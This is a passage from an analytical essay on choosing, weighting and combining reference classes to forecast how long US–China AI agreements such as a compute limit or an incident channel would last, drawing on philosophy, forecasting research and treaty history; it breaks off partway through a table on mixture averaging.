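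The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the same difficulty in a 1949 passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. If two classes overlap, the forecaster should use the cases that belong to both, so an estimate for a 21-year-old with tuberculosis should come from other 21-year-olds with tuberculosis.

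An insurer with millions of records can follow this advice, but the narrowest class for the incident channel, agreements about AI between the United States and China, is almost empty. The only earlier agreement with much of a history is the Biden–Xi talks, which lapsed after one session. Even that case has no clear outcome, because the talks are less than five years old and the 2026 dialogue could count as their revival.

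To get more cases, the forecaster has to drop a feature, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which. Dropping AI leaves US–China commitments in general, and two of the four old enough to assess were still operating after five years. Dropping China gives crisis agreements between nuclear rivals, and none of the eight American–Soviet ones had ended by January 2020. Neither class contains the other, so neither is narrower. The two counts also measure different outcomes, participation in the first and formal survival in the second.

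Philosophers often treated the problem as an objection to one theory, frequentism, which defines probability as frequency within a class. Alan Hájek argued in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main theories face it as well. For example, someone who thinks of probability as personal belief can avoid the problem only by allowing any consistent set of beliefs. If beliefs must also match known frequencies, that person has to say which class's frequencies to use.

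Hájek thinks a single event has no true probability until someone specifies a reference class, and he concedes that the problem of which class to rely on in practice remains. *A Unifying Perspective* concludes that there isn't really a problem, since it treats probabilities as the predictions of models. Two classes can then give different probabilities without contradiction, much as two weather models can. That may resolve the philosophical question, but a forecaster with two conflicting base rates still has to decide which to trust.

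### Reference class tennis

In *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, a user called taw (2009) complained that a determined person could find a class to support any conclusion. In taw's example, climate researchers are very reliable if they count as mainstream scientists, much less reliable if they count as members of a politicised field, and almost always wrong if they count as prophets of doom. In a November 2009 comment, apparently the first use of the phrase, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that many disputes ended in "a game of reference class tennis", in which each side responds with its own class. He preferred to examine how the thing itself works.

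Yudkowsky had raised the underlying objection four years earlier, in an email exchange with the economist Robin Hanson. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Yudkowsky (2005) argued that the outside view needs cases almost as alike as repeated draws from the same source. He thought people who use looser analogies tend to choose them after deciding on the answer. Hanson replied that useful comparisons don't require such close similarity. He suggested collecting past predictions of supposedly unprecedented events and checking how often they came true, with a regression to account for their other features. Yudkowsky answered that Hanson must have had a good idea of what this class would show when he chose it, and asked why not use predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in "n".

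Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008) shows how a dispute over reference classes gets stuck. A character called Plato reasons that life comes from death, because waking comes from sleep. His opponent replies that life might equally resemble a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Watching more sleepers or candles can't settle which comparison is right. Yudkowsky's solution is to argue about causes, because evidence can at least test that disagreement.

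Yudkowsky later suggested that if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and shouldn't call it an outside view. The incident channel passes this test when the class is US–China commitments, because maritime safety talks and a promise to buy soybeans already have little in common. The compute limit probably fails when the class is caps on warships, tanks and missiles, since it would restrict private companies and a largely civilian technology. A drawback of the test is that it is easier to pass with a more varied class, even though the average of such a class is less informative.

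Despite the complaint about climate science, taw defended the outside view on the grounds that even a fairly bad reference class beat the best inside view people could realistically manage. Another commenter pointed out that looking at the thing itself is often too difficult. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that simple statistical rules generally outperformed political experts. This is some evidence for using base rates, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. Hanson wanted to settle the matter by collecting old disputes and counting which style of argument had turned out right. But someone would have to choose which disputes to count, which raises the same problem.

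Some of the disagreement is about words. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, complained in 2021 that people had started to say "outside view" when they meant extending a trend, deferring to experts, averaging several models or distrusting anything that sounded like science fiction. He argued that the term gave these methods the good reputation of reference class forecasting, and recommended that people drop it and name the method they were using. His advice is useful here because "the outside view is that a compute treaty would collapse" could mean that two of five similar caps failed within ten years, or only that the idea sounds far-fetched. Yudkowsky doubted that a ban on the term would help, because people would just start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting".

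### Consulting many classes

In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed using several reference classes at once and weighting each by its relevance. He also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that there are others. One reader asked whether choosing and combining classes wasn't just the inside view again. Another replied that it needn't be, if the forecaster fixed the set of classes before formulating the question.

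David Manheim, who has competed successfully in forecasting tournaments, makes a similar case in *Multitudinous outside views* (2020). He lists several ways to estimate how long North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, will live. Men in North Korea live to 68 on average. Kim's father reached 70 and his grandfather 82, but his brother died at 46. The most relevant class might be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Muammar Gaddafi after he gave up his weapons programme, but Kim is its only member. A demographer and a political scientist would choose different classes because they have different models of what might kill him. Manheim advises consulting many such models.

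One reader objected that the post didn't explain how to choose between the classes, and offered $100 to anyone who could solve that problem by the end of the following year. Manheim doubted that weights were the right answer. He expected that in difficult fields, forecasters who understood causes and then applied reference classes would beat those who only looked for better classes. This is close to Yudkowsky's position, so the two camps disagree less than the tennis metaphor suggests. Both accept that a class is only as useful as the causal explanation connecting its members to the new case.

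### The argument over nuclear analogies

AI governance has a long-running dispute of this kind over whether nuclear weapons are a good guide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI. They cover the early years of a powerful new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules. The analogy is also popular outside research. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

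People use nuclear history to support different proposals. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues draw on deterrence theory to suggest that rival states could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. Cullen O'Keefe models "Chips for Peace" on President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme. His plan would share benefits with countries that accept safety rules and restrict chip supplies to the rest. Others study the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others from getting the bomb.

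Critics say AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and software is harder to monitor than uranium. Even chips, the nearest equivalent to uranium, give off no radiation that would help inspectors find them. There is also no consensus about AI's dangers like the one about nuclear weapons that followed the bombing of Hiroshima.

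Hatz replies that many uses of the nuclear analogy don't depend on similarity. Researchers can use terms from nuclear strategy to describe rivalry, treat its failures as warnings, and point to its boldest proposals to make bold ones for AI easier to discuss. Sometimes they learn from the differences, as when they work out why a nuclear inspection method would fail for software.

This is a good defence of the analogy for those purposes, but it doesn't justify using nuclear treaties to set a base rate. Counting them makes sense only if what made them last or fail would also affect an AI treaty. A forecaster could accept everything Hatz says and still exclude them, or think the nuclear agency a hopeless model for AI and still include them, because fear that a rival is cheating doesn't depend on the technology being nuclear.

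The 43 works can't show whether nuclear weapons are a better comparison than aviation or finance, because Hatz searched for works that use nuclear cases. Hatz also excluded works that discuss the analogy without examining a case or theory in enough depth, so the sample leaves out some of the strongest criticism, in magazines such as *Foreign Affairs*, although Hatz does discuss it. The reviewed works also repeat the warning that nuclear history happened only once, which applies to any forecast here.

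Even people who accept the nuclear comparison have to choose a reference class within it. The main US–Russian security agreements imply a ten-year survival rate of about 63%, while the crisis agreements between the same two governments imply at least 91%. The Baruch Plan belongs in neither class because it never took effect.

### Choosing features before seeing outcomes

The simplest remedy is to agree on the reference classes before anyone knows what forecasts they will produce. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* notes that this already works for forecasting the cost of public projects.

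Suppose a treaty has a 60% chance of lasting, and five defensible reference classes give estimates that scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (all invented numbers). If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of the five estimates will on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the true figure, and the lowest will be the same distance below it. An optimist who picks the highest estimate after seeing the results will therefore report about 77% on average, and a pessimist who picks the lowest will report about 43%, a gap that comes entirely from noise and selective choice.

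Choosing in advance removes this advantage, but it doesn't settle which features the two sides should write down. It is also hard to do honestly with famous treaties, because anyone who knows enough to list the relevant features of arms control agreements also knows that the INF Treaty collapsed. Forecasters can partly solve this by taking the features from the new agreement, such as how many parties could end it and how much each would give up, and having somebody else look up how agreements with those features fared. They can also register their classes now and score them on agreements that end later, but testing forecasts of ten-year survival this way would take a decade.

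### Letting the data select the class

Courts face the same problem. In an American case from the 1990s, a court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi had smuggled on seven earlier trips. The prosecution used the amounts that customs officers had found on other Nigerian smugglers at the same New York airport. Shonubi also worked as a toll collector, and legal scholars have asked why the right reference class is smugglers rather than toll collectors.

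Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, notes that similar questions arise over the rarity of a DNA profile, the value of damaged property and the chance that a defendant will reoffend. If no principle favours one class over another, lawyers can manipulate the statistics. Cheng's full article, *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem* (2009), borrows a method from statistics called model selection. The method treats each class as a model, and the better model fits the data well without being needlessly detailed. This also makes the task manageable, because a court can compare the classes that the two sides propose and ignore the countless others.

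A common measure is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of rates the model estimates, and L is the probability the fitted model assigns to the outcomes that occurred. A lower score is better. Suppose researchers want to know whether treaties and non-binding pledges should be separate classes. The next table shows two invented sets of records with the same survival rates, 80% for treaties and 40% for pledges, but one set has twice as many cases as the other.

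| Invented record | AIC with one class | AIC with two classes | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 treaties and 4 of 10 pledges survived | 28.9 | 27.5 | Two classes |
| 4 of 5 treaties and 2 of 5 pledges survived | 15.5 | 15.7 | One class |

Ten cases of each kind are enough to justify a separate rate for each, but with only five of each, the two kinds should be pooled under this method, even though the gap in survival is just as large. Model selection can therefore settle how finely to divide a given set of cases. For AI agreements, the division will often be coarse because there are so few cases.

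AIC does not settle which cases belong in the reference class. AIC scores are comparable only when every model is fitted to the same outcomes, so researchers cannot use them to compare the American agreements in Nyarko's dataset with the alliances in Leeds and Savun's as they stand. Researchers would first have to combine the two datasets and apply the same definition of survival to every case.

Franklin's reply to Cheng, *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (2010), uses the example of Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually aren't. Franklin proposes defining the class by every feature that makes a difference to the outcome, and researchers can use data to find out which features do. For Nixon, they could check how many other Quaker Republicans were pacifists. For the compute limit, several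 of the features that probably matter have never occurred together, so the data can't show their combined effect.

### Testing classes on held-out cases

Another remedy is to hide some cases, predict them from the rest, and keep whichever classes predict best. *GPS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for automated policy analysis, does this for governance failures. Given earlier examples from fields such as public health and export controls, a system correctly identified how governance had failed for 83% of the hidden cases, compared with 75% without those examples. Matching cases by surface resemblance did not work, but matching them by mechanism worked fairly well, even when the system had to predict recent cases from historical ones. The right family of failure was then among its top two guesses about 80% of the time.

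This is encouraging for using older agreements to forecast AI ones. It also supports choosing cases by why they lasted or failed, which is the reason to compare the compute limit with Kyoto. But the evidence is limited. No standard set of correct answers exists for how governance fails, so the outside checks in *GPS-Bench* rely on 26 reports of AI incidents and 11 failures with an official inquiry. *GPS-Bench* also tests what kind of failure occurred, while a forecaster needs to know how long an agreement lasts.

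We can run the same kind of test on the 13 limits on fast-changing weapons from Scharre and Lamberth's list. Two of the six limits on weapons already in service succeeded, compared with four of the other seven, so the two groups may belong in separate classes. To test this, we can remove each agreement in turn, predict its outcome from the others, and calculate the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A lower score means the forecasts were closer to the outcomes.

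| Forecasting method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Separate rates for weapons in service and not in service | 0.33 |
| One rate for all 13 | 0.29 |
| 50% every time | 0.25 |

The separate classes do worst, and neither method beats a forecaster who always answers 50%. The distinction may still be useful. Even if the true success rates were 33% and 57%, researchers would need about 70 cases of each kind to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and there haven't been that many limits on new weapons.

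When there are many similar cases, testing on held-out cases can settle which reference classes predict well. A hospital that forecasts thousands of readmissions can take the patients on whom two models disagree, wait for the outcomes, and discard or correct the model that predicted worse. A single US–China treaty has only one outcome, so forecasters can't test their reference classes on it this way. Even with many cases, they have to judge whether the future will resemble the cases they held out.

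### Reporting the range

If nobody can show that one class is right, forecasters can report what all the defensible ones imply. For the compute limit's chance of still being in force after ten years, the main candidates are:

| Class | Ten-year survival | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral alliances | 50% | Parties promise help and don't limit themselves |
| Peacetime caps on rival great powers | 60% | Only five cases |
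| Main US–Russian security agreements | 63% | Nearly all depended on one relationship |
| Agreements the US signed and ratified | 88% | Mostly routine |
| Export control groups | 95% | Mostly friendly members, few demands |

The table shows that the answer ranges from 50% to 95% depending on the choice of class, which someone arguing for a single class could have hidden. If both sides accept that routine agreements and groups of allies require too little of their members to be good precedents, the range shrinks to 50–63%. Most of the dispute is therefore about how much an agreement's burden affects its survival, a causal question that people can argue about with evidence.

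The narrower range doesn't justify much confidence. Two of the five caps, the INF and CFE treaties, are also among the US–Russian agreements, so those rows partly rely on the same cases. Three survivors out of five is consistent with a true survival rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. Someone also has to decide which classes are defensible, and a side that is losing the argument can widen the range by adding an extreme one. Forecasters who need a single probability still have to decide how much weight to give each remaining class.

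## How should similarity to AI set the weights?

A forecaster can set the weights by comparing each class of past agreements with the AI agreement on the features that make agreements last or fail. If caps on warships and missiles resemble a compute limit in those respects more than environmental treaties do, the record of those caps should count for more. The forecaster has to choose the features, score each class on them, and decide how quickly a class loses weight as it becomes less similar.

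### What makes an agreement hard to keep

Scholars of international relations call these features the problem structure: the incentives, number of actors, ease of detection and pace of change that affect an agreement. The political scientist Arild Underdal distinguishes benign problems from malign ones. In a benign problem, the parties mainly need to coordinate, as when neighbouring countries agree on who will use which radio frequencies. Neither gains by breaking the agreement alone, because interference would hurt both. In a malign problem, each party would like to cheat while the others comply. Suppose two governments each get a benefit of 10 if both keep a deal. If a government that breaks it alone gets only 4, the deal needs little policing. If that government gets 15 instead, each has a reason to cheat and to fear that the other will.

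Negotiators can sometimes change these incentives, so problem structure depends partly on a treaty's design. Scott Barrett argues that a treaty has to make compliance worthwhile for each member, since no world government will enforce it. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions.

In a study of oil pollution from tankers, the political scientist Ronald Mitchell showed how much detection matters. One set of international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and many captains ignored it because nobody was watching. Another set required expensive equipment that reduced the need for discharges. Inspectors could check for the equipment in port, and nearly all owners installed it. The industry and the governments were the same in both cases, so the difference in compliance probably came from the rules. This result is encouraging for a compute limit that relies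 on counting chips.

Koremenos coded the 234 agreements in the UN sample for the problems they had to solve, including the temptation to cheat, uncertainty about what others are doing and uncertainty about the future. Governments facing an uncertain future were more likely to give an agreement a fixed term. This research suggests what to score when judging how similar a past agreement is to an AI agreement, but none of it provides a yearly hazard for each kind of problem.

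### Scoring the classes

The scores below run from 0 (easy for an agreement to cope with) to 3 (hard).

| Feature | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Temptation to cheat | No party gains by breaking the agreement alone | Every party does |
| Key parties, whose exit would end the agreement in practice | Two | More than 20 |
| Difficulty of detection | A breach is obvious at once | A breach can stay hidden for years |
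| Gain from a breach | Negligible | Could decide a rivalry between great powers |
| Pace of change | Little change in a decade | Major change within a year |

Three to five key parties score 1, and six to 20 score 2. The next table scores both running cases and five classes, all by judgement. It leaves out G7 and G20 pledges, which have no survival rate to weight, and the universal weapons treaties, whose survival depends heavily on their having nearly 200 members.

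| | Temptation | Key parties | Detection | Gain | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compute limit** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Incident channel** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peacetime caps on rival great powers | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| US–China commitments | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Export control groups | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Environmental treaties | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| American–Soviet crisis agreements | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

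*Temptation.* A side that cheated alone would gain a lead under a compute limit or a cap on forces. Members of export control groups and environmental treaties also benefit when others hold back, but export control members usually share a purpose, and the Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out. The US–China commitments are mixed, since there is a temptation to steal trade secrets but little reason to skip a maritime safety meeting. The crisis agreements and the incident channel mostly serve a shared interest. Wu reported that some experts valued the September summit because its working groups could keep problems from escalating. A government might still want to hide an embarrassing AI incident or harass a rival's ships.

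The compute limit, the channel, the US–China commitments and the crisis agreements each have two key parties. Most of the caps had between two and five. Export controls depend on a few main suppliers, and climate treaties need perhaps a dozen large emitters.

*Detection.* A dead hotline is obvious, and so is a missile launch without the promised notice. The channel scores 1 because silence on the line is easy to notice but an unreported incident isn't. Warships, tanks and missed purchases are hard to hide, and scientists caught the CFC-11 emissions by sampling the air. Export licences are mostly confidential, so they score 3. Schwab writes in *Arms Control Trigger Mechanisms* that AI can't be adequately inspected by physical means, which would justify a 3 for AI in general. The compute limit gets a 2 because inspectors can count chips but can't easily see what developers do with them.

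A party could gain both a military and an economic lead by successfully breaching the compute limit, while breaching a cap on forces brings mainly a military lead. An extra export sale, stolen trade secrets or the money Canada saved by leaving Kyoto are worth much less. Concealing an AI incident would also bring a limited gain, and ignoring a hotline almost none.

*Pace.* Finke notes that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The proposed four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on that figure. Battleships took years to build. Export control lists mix fast-changing items such as chips with slow-changing ones such as machine tools. The channel gets a 1 because officials will have to keep revising what counts as an incident, even though new models can't make the channel itself obsolete. The US–China commitments also get a 1 because most of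 them concern trade and military contacts, which change more slowly than cyber attacks or AI. The environmental problems develop over decades, and a hotline needs only an occasional upgrade.

### From scores to weights

The distance between a class and a running case is the average difference between their scores. If x is a running case's score on a feature, y is the class's score and v is the importance of that feature, then

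D = Σ v × |x − y| / Σ v

With equal importance for all five features, the caps differ from the compute limit by 0, 1, 1, 1 and 2 points, so D = 5/5, or 1. Distance then has to become a weight. The formula used earlier to discount old cases works here too, with distance in place of age:

weight = 0.5^(D / H)

H is the distance at which the weight halves. Setting H to half a point, which is another judgement, and rescaling the weights to add up to 100% gives this table:

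| Class | Distance from compute limit | Weight | Distance from incident channel | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime caps on rival great powers | 1.0 | 32% | 0.8 | 16% |
| US–China commitments | 1.2 | 24% | 0.2 | 36% |
| Export control groups | 1.2 | 24% | 1.0 | 12% |
| Environmental treaties | 1.8 | 11% | 0.8 | 16% |
| American–Soviet crisis agreements | 2.0 | 8% | 0.6 | 21% |

(Here and below, rounding means that some columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

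One feature might matter more than the others, so the next table shows how the compute limit's weights change if a single feature counts double.

| Class | All equal | Gain doubled | Pace doubled | Key parties doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime caps on rival great powers | 32% | 36% | 30% | 29% |
| US–China commitments | 24% | 23% | 24% | 29% |
| Export control groups | 24% | 23% | 30% | 23% |
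| Environmental treaties | 11% | 11% | 9% | 9% |
| American–Soviet crisis agreements | 8% | 7% | 7% | 11% |

No weight changes by more than about six percentage points, although doubling the pace of change brings export control groups level with the caps. For the incident channel, doubling temptation raises the weight of the crisis agreements from 21% to 26% and lowers that of the US–China commitments from 36% to 32%.

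Other choices matter more. Raising the caps' score for pace from 1 to 2, which someone thinking of cruisers might well do, lifts their weight from 32% to 39%. Changing H has a larger effect. The caps get 43% with H at a quarter of a point and 26% with H at a full point, which is not far from the 20% each class would get if similarity didn't matter.

The scores also partly count the same thing twice, because temptation and gain separate these classes almost identically. Doubling either one changes the compute limit's weights in exactly the same way. The Mahalanobis distance can correct for this by counting a difference for less when it usually accompanies another, but five classes are far too few to estimate how features move together.

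A more serious weakness is that the five features leave out whether the parties are rivals. Export control groups get 24% of the weight for the compute limit even though most of their members are friendly. Adding rivalry as a sixth feature, scored 3 for the compute limit, the caps, the US–China commitments and the crisis agreements, and 1 for the other two classes, reduces the export control groups' weight to 17%. The features also leave out legal form, so the US–China commitments get a substantial weight although none of them was a binding limit on both sides' power. Hindsight can also bias the scores, as it can bias the choice of classes.

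Some researchers exclude cases that fail a test instead of weighting them by degree of similarity. Schwab kept only agreements in the Uppsala database that dated from 1963 or later, had the United States, Russia or China as a signatory, and dealt with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. This gives every agreement a weight of 1 or 0. The method is easy to explain and check, but it gives an agreement that narrowly fails one test the same zero weight as a postal treaty.

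### Case-based decision theory

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this kind of reasoning into a formal theory in 1995. Standard theory has people list the possible states of the world, give each a probability and choose the act with the best expected result. In case-based decision theory, people instead recall past problems and judge an act by how well it worked in them, giving more weight to problems that resemble the present one. If p is the present problem, q is a past problem in which someone chose act a, and r is the result, then the value of the act is

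U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

where s measures similarity and u measures how good the result was. *Correlation neglect and case-based decisions* (2018) explains that Gilboa and Schmeidler meant this to complement the standard theory when nobody knows the possible states. That describes AI agreements fairly well, since negotiators can't list everything that AI might do to a treaty over ten years.

For forecasting, the equivalent is a weighted share of past cases. If y is 1 for an agreement that lasted and 0 for one that didn't, the forecast is

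P(lasts) = Σ s × y / Σ s

Suppose two agreements with similarities of 1 and 0.25 lasted, and one with a similarity of 0.5 ended. The forecast is 1.25 / 1.75, or 71%, compared with a plain base rate of 67%. If every case is equally similar, the formula gives the base rate. Gilboa, Schmeidler and their colleagues later derived this formula from simple assumptions about how people should combine two sets of cases. They also showed that, under some further assumptions, similarity should fall exponentially with distance, as it does in the weights above.

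The theory doesn't determine which features count or how much, because it treats similarity as each person's own judgement. Forecasters can estimate similarity from data if they have enough cases. The theory also weights individual cases rather than classes, so a class with eight agreements would count twice as much as an equally similar class with four.

### Weapons, ozone or both?

Finke compares unrestricted AI development to nuclear and biological weapons because both carry a substantial chance of human extinction. Finke also compares restricting AI to protecting the environment, since both may mean giving up economic gains in the short term. A forecaster who accepts these comparisons would include both weapons and environmental agreements, rather than treating AI as simply another weapon.

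Finke considers START I perhaps the closest match among individual treaties, because it combined limits for two rivals with detailed technical rules and sophisticated verification. Under the scoring above, START I would also be closer to the compute limit than the caps as a class are (0.8 points away rather than 1.0), because it had only two key parties. Its other scores would match those of the caps. Finke also sees similarities in the Washington Naval Treaty, which set numerical limits on ships that nobody had built yet, and in the ABM Treaty, which made both sides give up a possible military advantage.

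The environmental comparison is weaker on timing. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, mainly committed governments to research, and binding limits followed two years later. Finke points out that ozone depletion was slow and roughly linear, whereas AI development is fast and exponential, so an AI agreement would need restrictions from the start. This supports giving environmental treaties some weight, but less than the caps.

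Finke was looking for ways to end an agreement and didn't assign weights. The size of the danger, which is central to this comparison, could also lengthen or shorten an agreement's life. Fear of extinction might make governments cling to a treaty, or make each more afraid of obeying while the other cheats.

### An early forecast with explicit weights

In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the research group Rethink Priorities, used weighted reference classes to forecast how long the United States and China would take to agree on safety rules for AI training. The forecast assumed that political leaders and the public had already become very worried about extreme risks from AI. Guest chose five classes and set their weights by judgement.

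| Class | Weight | Average time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between the US and the Soviet Union or Russia | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Those that concerned security and that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 |

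The weighted average is about 4.5 years. Guest lowered it to about four, mainly because frightened governments would probably negotiate faster than usual, and gave a 90% range of two to eight years.

Most of the classes give similar answers, so only the safeguards agreements, under which countries accept nuclear inspections, affect the result much. Without them, the average falls to 3.3 years. The weights matter far less, since equal weights would give 4.6 years. The safeguards class stands out partly because Guest measured it from the date a country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty until its safeguards agreement took effect, while the times for the multilateral agreements stop at signature.

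The last class in the table is also a subset of the one above it, so its agreements count twice. Guest acknowledged that this overlap makes the evidence look less varied than it is.

This is a good model of how to present a weighted forecast, because readers can change a weight and see the effect. But its five averages don't help predict how long a treaty will last, since one that took three years to negotiate could last for three years or thirty.

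### Does weighting by similarity improve forecasts?

*Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) reports the most relevant test. Green and Armstrong gave experts disguised descriptions of eight real conflicts, such as a nurses' pay dispute and a hostile takeover bid, and asked them to pick the outcome from a short list. Some experts used only their judgement. Others had to list similar past cases, rate the similarity of each from 0 to 10, and note which outcome on the list it matched. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of each expert's highest-rated case as that expert's forecast.

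| Method | Correct forecasts |
|---|---|
| Chance | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Highest-rated analogy | 46% |
| Highest-rated analogy, when the expert had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Analogies seem to have helped, although the 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts. Following the rule also helped. In the 22 cases where experts' forecasts contradicted their own analogies, the experts were right 25% of the time, while the rule would have been right 45% of the time.

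Green and Armstrong also tried combining all 210 analogies. Choosing the most common outcome, which counts every analogy equally, was right 40% of the time, and three ways of weighting the analogies by similarity were right 39% or 40%. So similarity ratings helped find the best analogy, but using them as graded weights was no better than ignoring them.

A later test found a smaller benefit from analogies. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked 55 experts to predict the results of two government schemes, a laptop subsidy for students and internet safety training for parents. Experts who recalled analogies before making their own forecasts were 8.4% more accurate than those who used unaided judgement. A group of five who shared their analogies and agreed on a forecast did 54.4% better, but one group is very little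 evidence. Role-playing may predict decisions in conflicts better than analogies do. In *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, simulated interactions between the parties gave the right answer 62% of the time, compared with 45% for structured analogies.

Business research gives more support to weighting cases by similarity. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In the first, on private-equity investments, a whole reference class worked better than a few analogies the investor already knew. Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns* describes what is apparently the same study, in which professionals predicted returns 50% higher for their own deals than for very similar outside ones. In the second test, on film revenues, weighting past films by similarity produced better forecasts than regression models did. *Forecasting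 Earnings Using k Nearest Neighbor Matching* (2021) reports a comparable result for company profits between 1978 and 2018. Forecasts based on the most similar companies had an average error about 27% smaller than those of a popular regression model.

The largest test is Theising's (2024) *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables*. It uses the record of a reference class to forecast a range of possible sales growth for each of 21,808 American firms, with data from 1950 to 2019. If the forecasts are well calibrated, 10% of firms should grow more slowly than their forecast's 10th percentile, 25% more slowly than its 25th, and so on. Theising added up the errors at nine such percentiles, so a perfect score is 0.

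| Reference class | Error, one year ahead |
|---|---|
| Firms in the same industry | 0.0653 |
| All firms | 0.0454 |
| Firms most similar on the best single variable | 0.0157 |
| Firms most similar on several variables | 0.0045 |

Grouping firms by industry, the class most people would choose first, gave worse forecasts than making no selection. The earlier *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) had also found that industry groups gave the worst forecasts one, three and five years ahead, but not ten years ahead. The best single variable for one-year forecasts was the change in a firm's profit margin over the previous six years. The equivalent mistake for treaties would be grouping them by subject, such as "arms control", without checking that the subject affects how long they last.

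These results overstate the benefit somewhat. Theising tried 67,420 combinations of variables and methods for each forecast length, so the best one probably won partly by luck. Even the industry classes missed by only about 0.7 percentage points on average at each of the nine points. The score also measures only calibration, so a method gets no credit for telling fast-growing firms from slow ones.

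### How far this carries over to treaties

Theising had more than 300,000 yearly observations, enough to discover that profit margins matter more than industry. The five classes weighted above contain 28 agreements in total, so the forecaster has to guess which features matter and can't check the guess. Theising's method also assumes that the link between a firm's features and its later growth stays stable. An era effect like the one that may have ended US–Russian arms control would break that assumption.

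Green and Armstrong's conflicts are closer to the running cases, because they depended on a few parties with opposing interests. But only one of the eight was between states, a dispute over water in which troops had moved to the border. In that case, 92% of the 12 forecasts made with structured analogies were right, compared with 50% of the eight made with unaided judgement, but these were all forecasts of a single event. The experts were also predicting how a current dispute would end, which is different from predicting whether an agreement will still be in force ten years later.

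How a forecaster describes the new case can also decide the result before any scoring begins. Green and Armstrong later applied their method to climate change, describing the case as "alarm over dangerous manmade global warming". That wording invites comparison with other alarms, especially false ones. *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013) found the general approach appealing but the execution "disturbingly flawed". Similarly, a forecaster will think of agreements on missiles if they call the compute limit "arms control", and of agreements on refrigerants if they call it "industrial regulation".

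The evidence therefore supports using similarity to choose which classes to include, but gives little support for fine differences in weight among them. For the compute limit, a forecaster could reasonably drop the crisis agreements, which are two points away on average, and set H at one point or more to keep the other classes' weights fairly close together. Graded weights did no better than equal ones in Green and Armstrong's test, so equal weights are a serious alternative to any set of similarity weights.

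## Should rival rates be averaged, pooled or multiplied?

After choosing reference classes and weights, a forecaster must still decide how to combine the rates. Two classes that each have a ten-year survival rate of 60% can produce a forecast of 60%, 36% or 69%, depending on the method and on what else the forecaster knows. The right method depends on whether the forecaster is unsure which class describes the agreement or knows that it belongs to both.

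### Averaging the probabilities

Suppose the incident channel will turn out to be either a well-run hotline with a yearly hazard of 2% or a loose understanding between leaders with a hazard of 15%, and the forecaster considers these equally likely. (Both hazards are invented.) The hotline would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years and the understanding a 20% chance. A mixture average is a weighted average of the probabilities given by several classes. If w is a class's weight and p is its probability, then

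P = Σ w × p

which here is 0.5 × 0.82 + 0.5 × 0.20, or 51%.

Averaging the hazards understates the channel's chance of lasting ten years. The average annual hazard is 8.5%, which gives a 41% chance, but the channel's actual hazard is either 2% or 15%. Out of 100 such channels, about 50 would have the 15% hazard, and more than half of those would end within five years. The remaining channels would then be mostly durable, so their average hazard would fall over time even though no single channel became safer.

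The forecaster should therefore change the weights as an agreement ages. If S(t) is the share of a class that survives t years, the weight on that class after t years is

new weight = w × S(t) / Σ w × S(t)

After five years, 90% of the durable class and 44% of the fragile class would still be in force, so if the agreement lasts that long, the weight on the durable class rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.44), or 67%.

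| Years survived (invented hazards) | Weight on the durable class | Chance of ending in the next year | Chance of lasting five more years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 8.5% | 67% |
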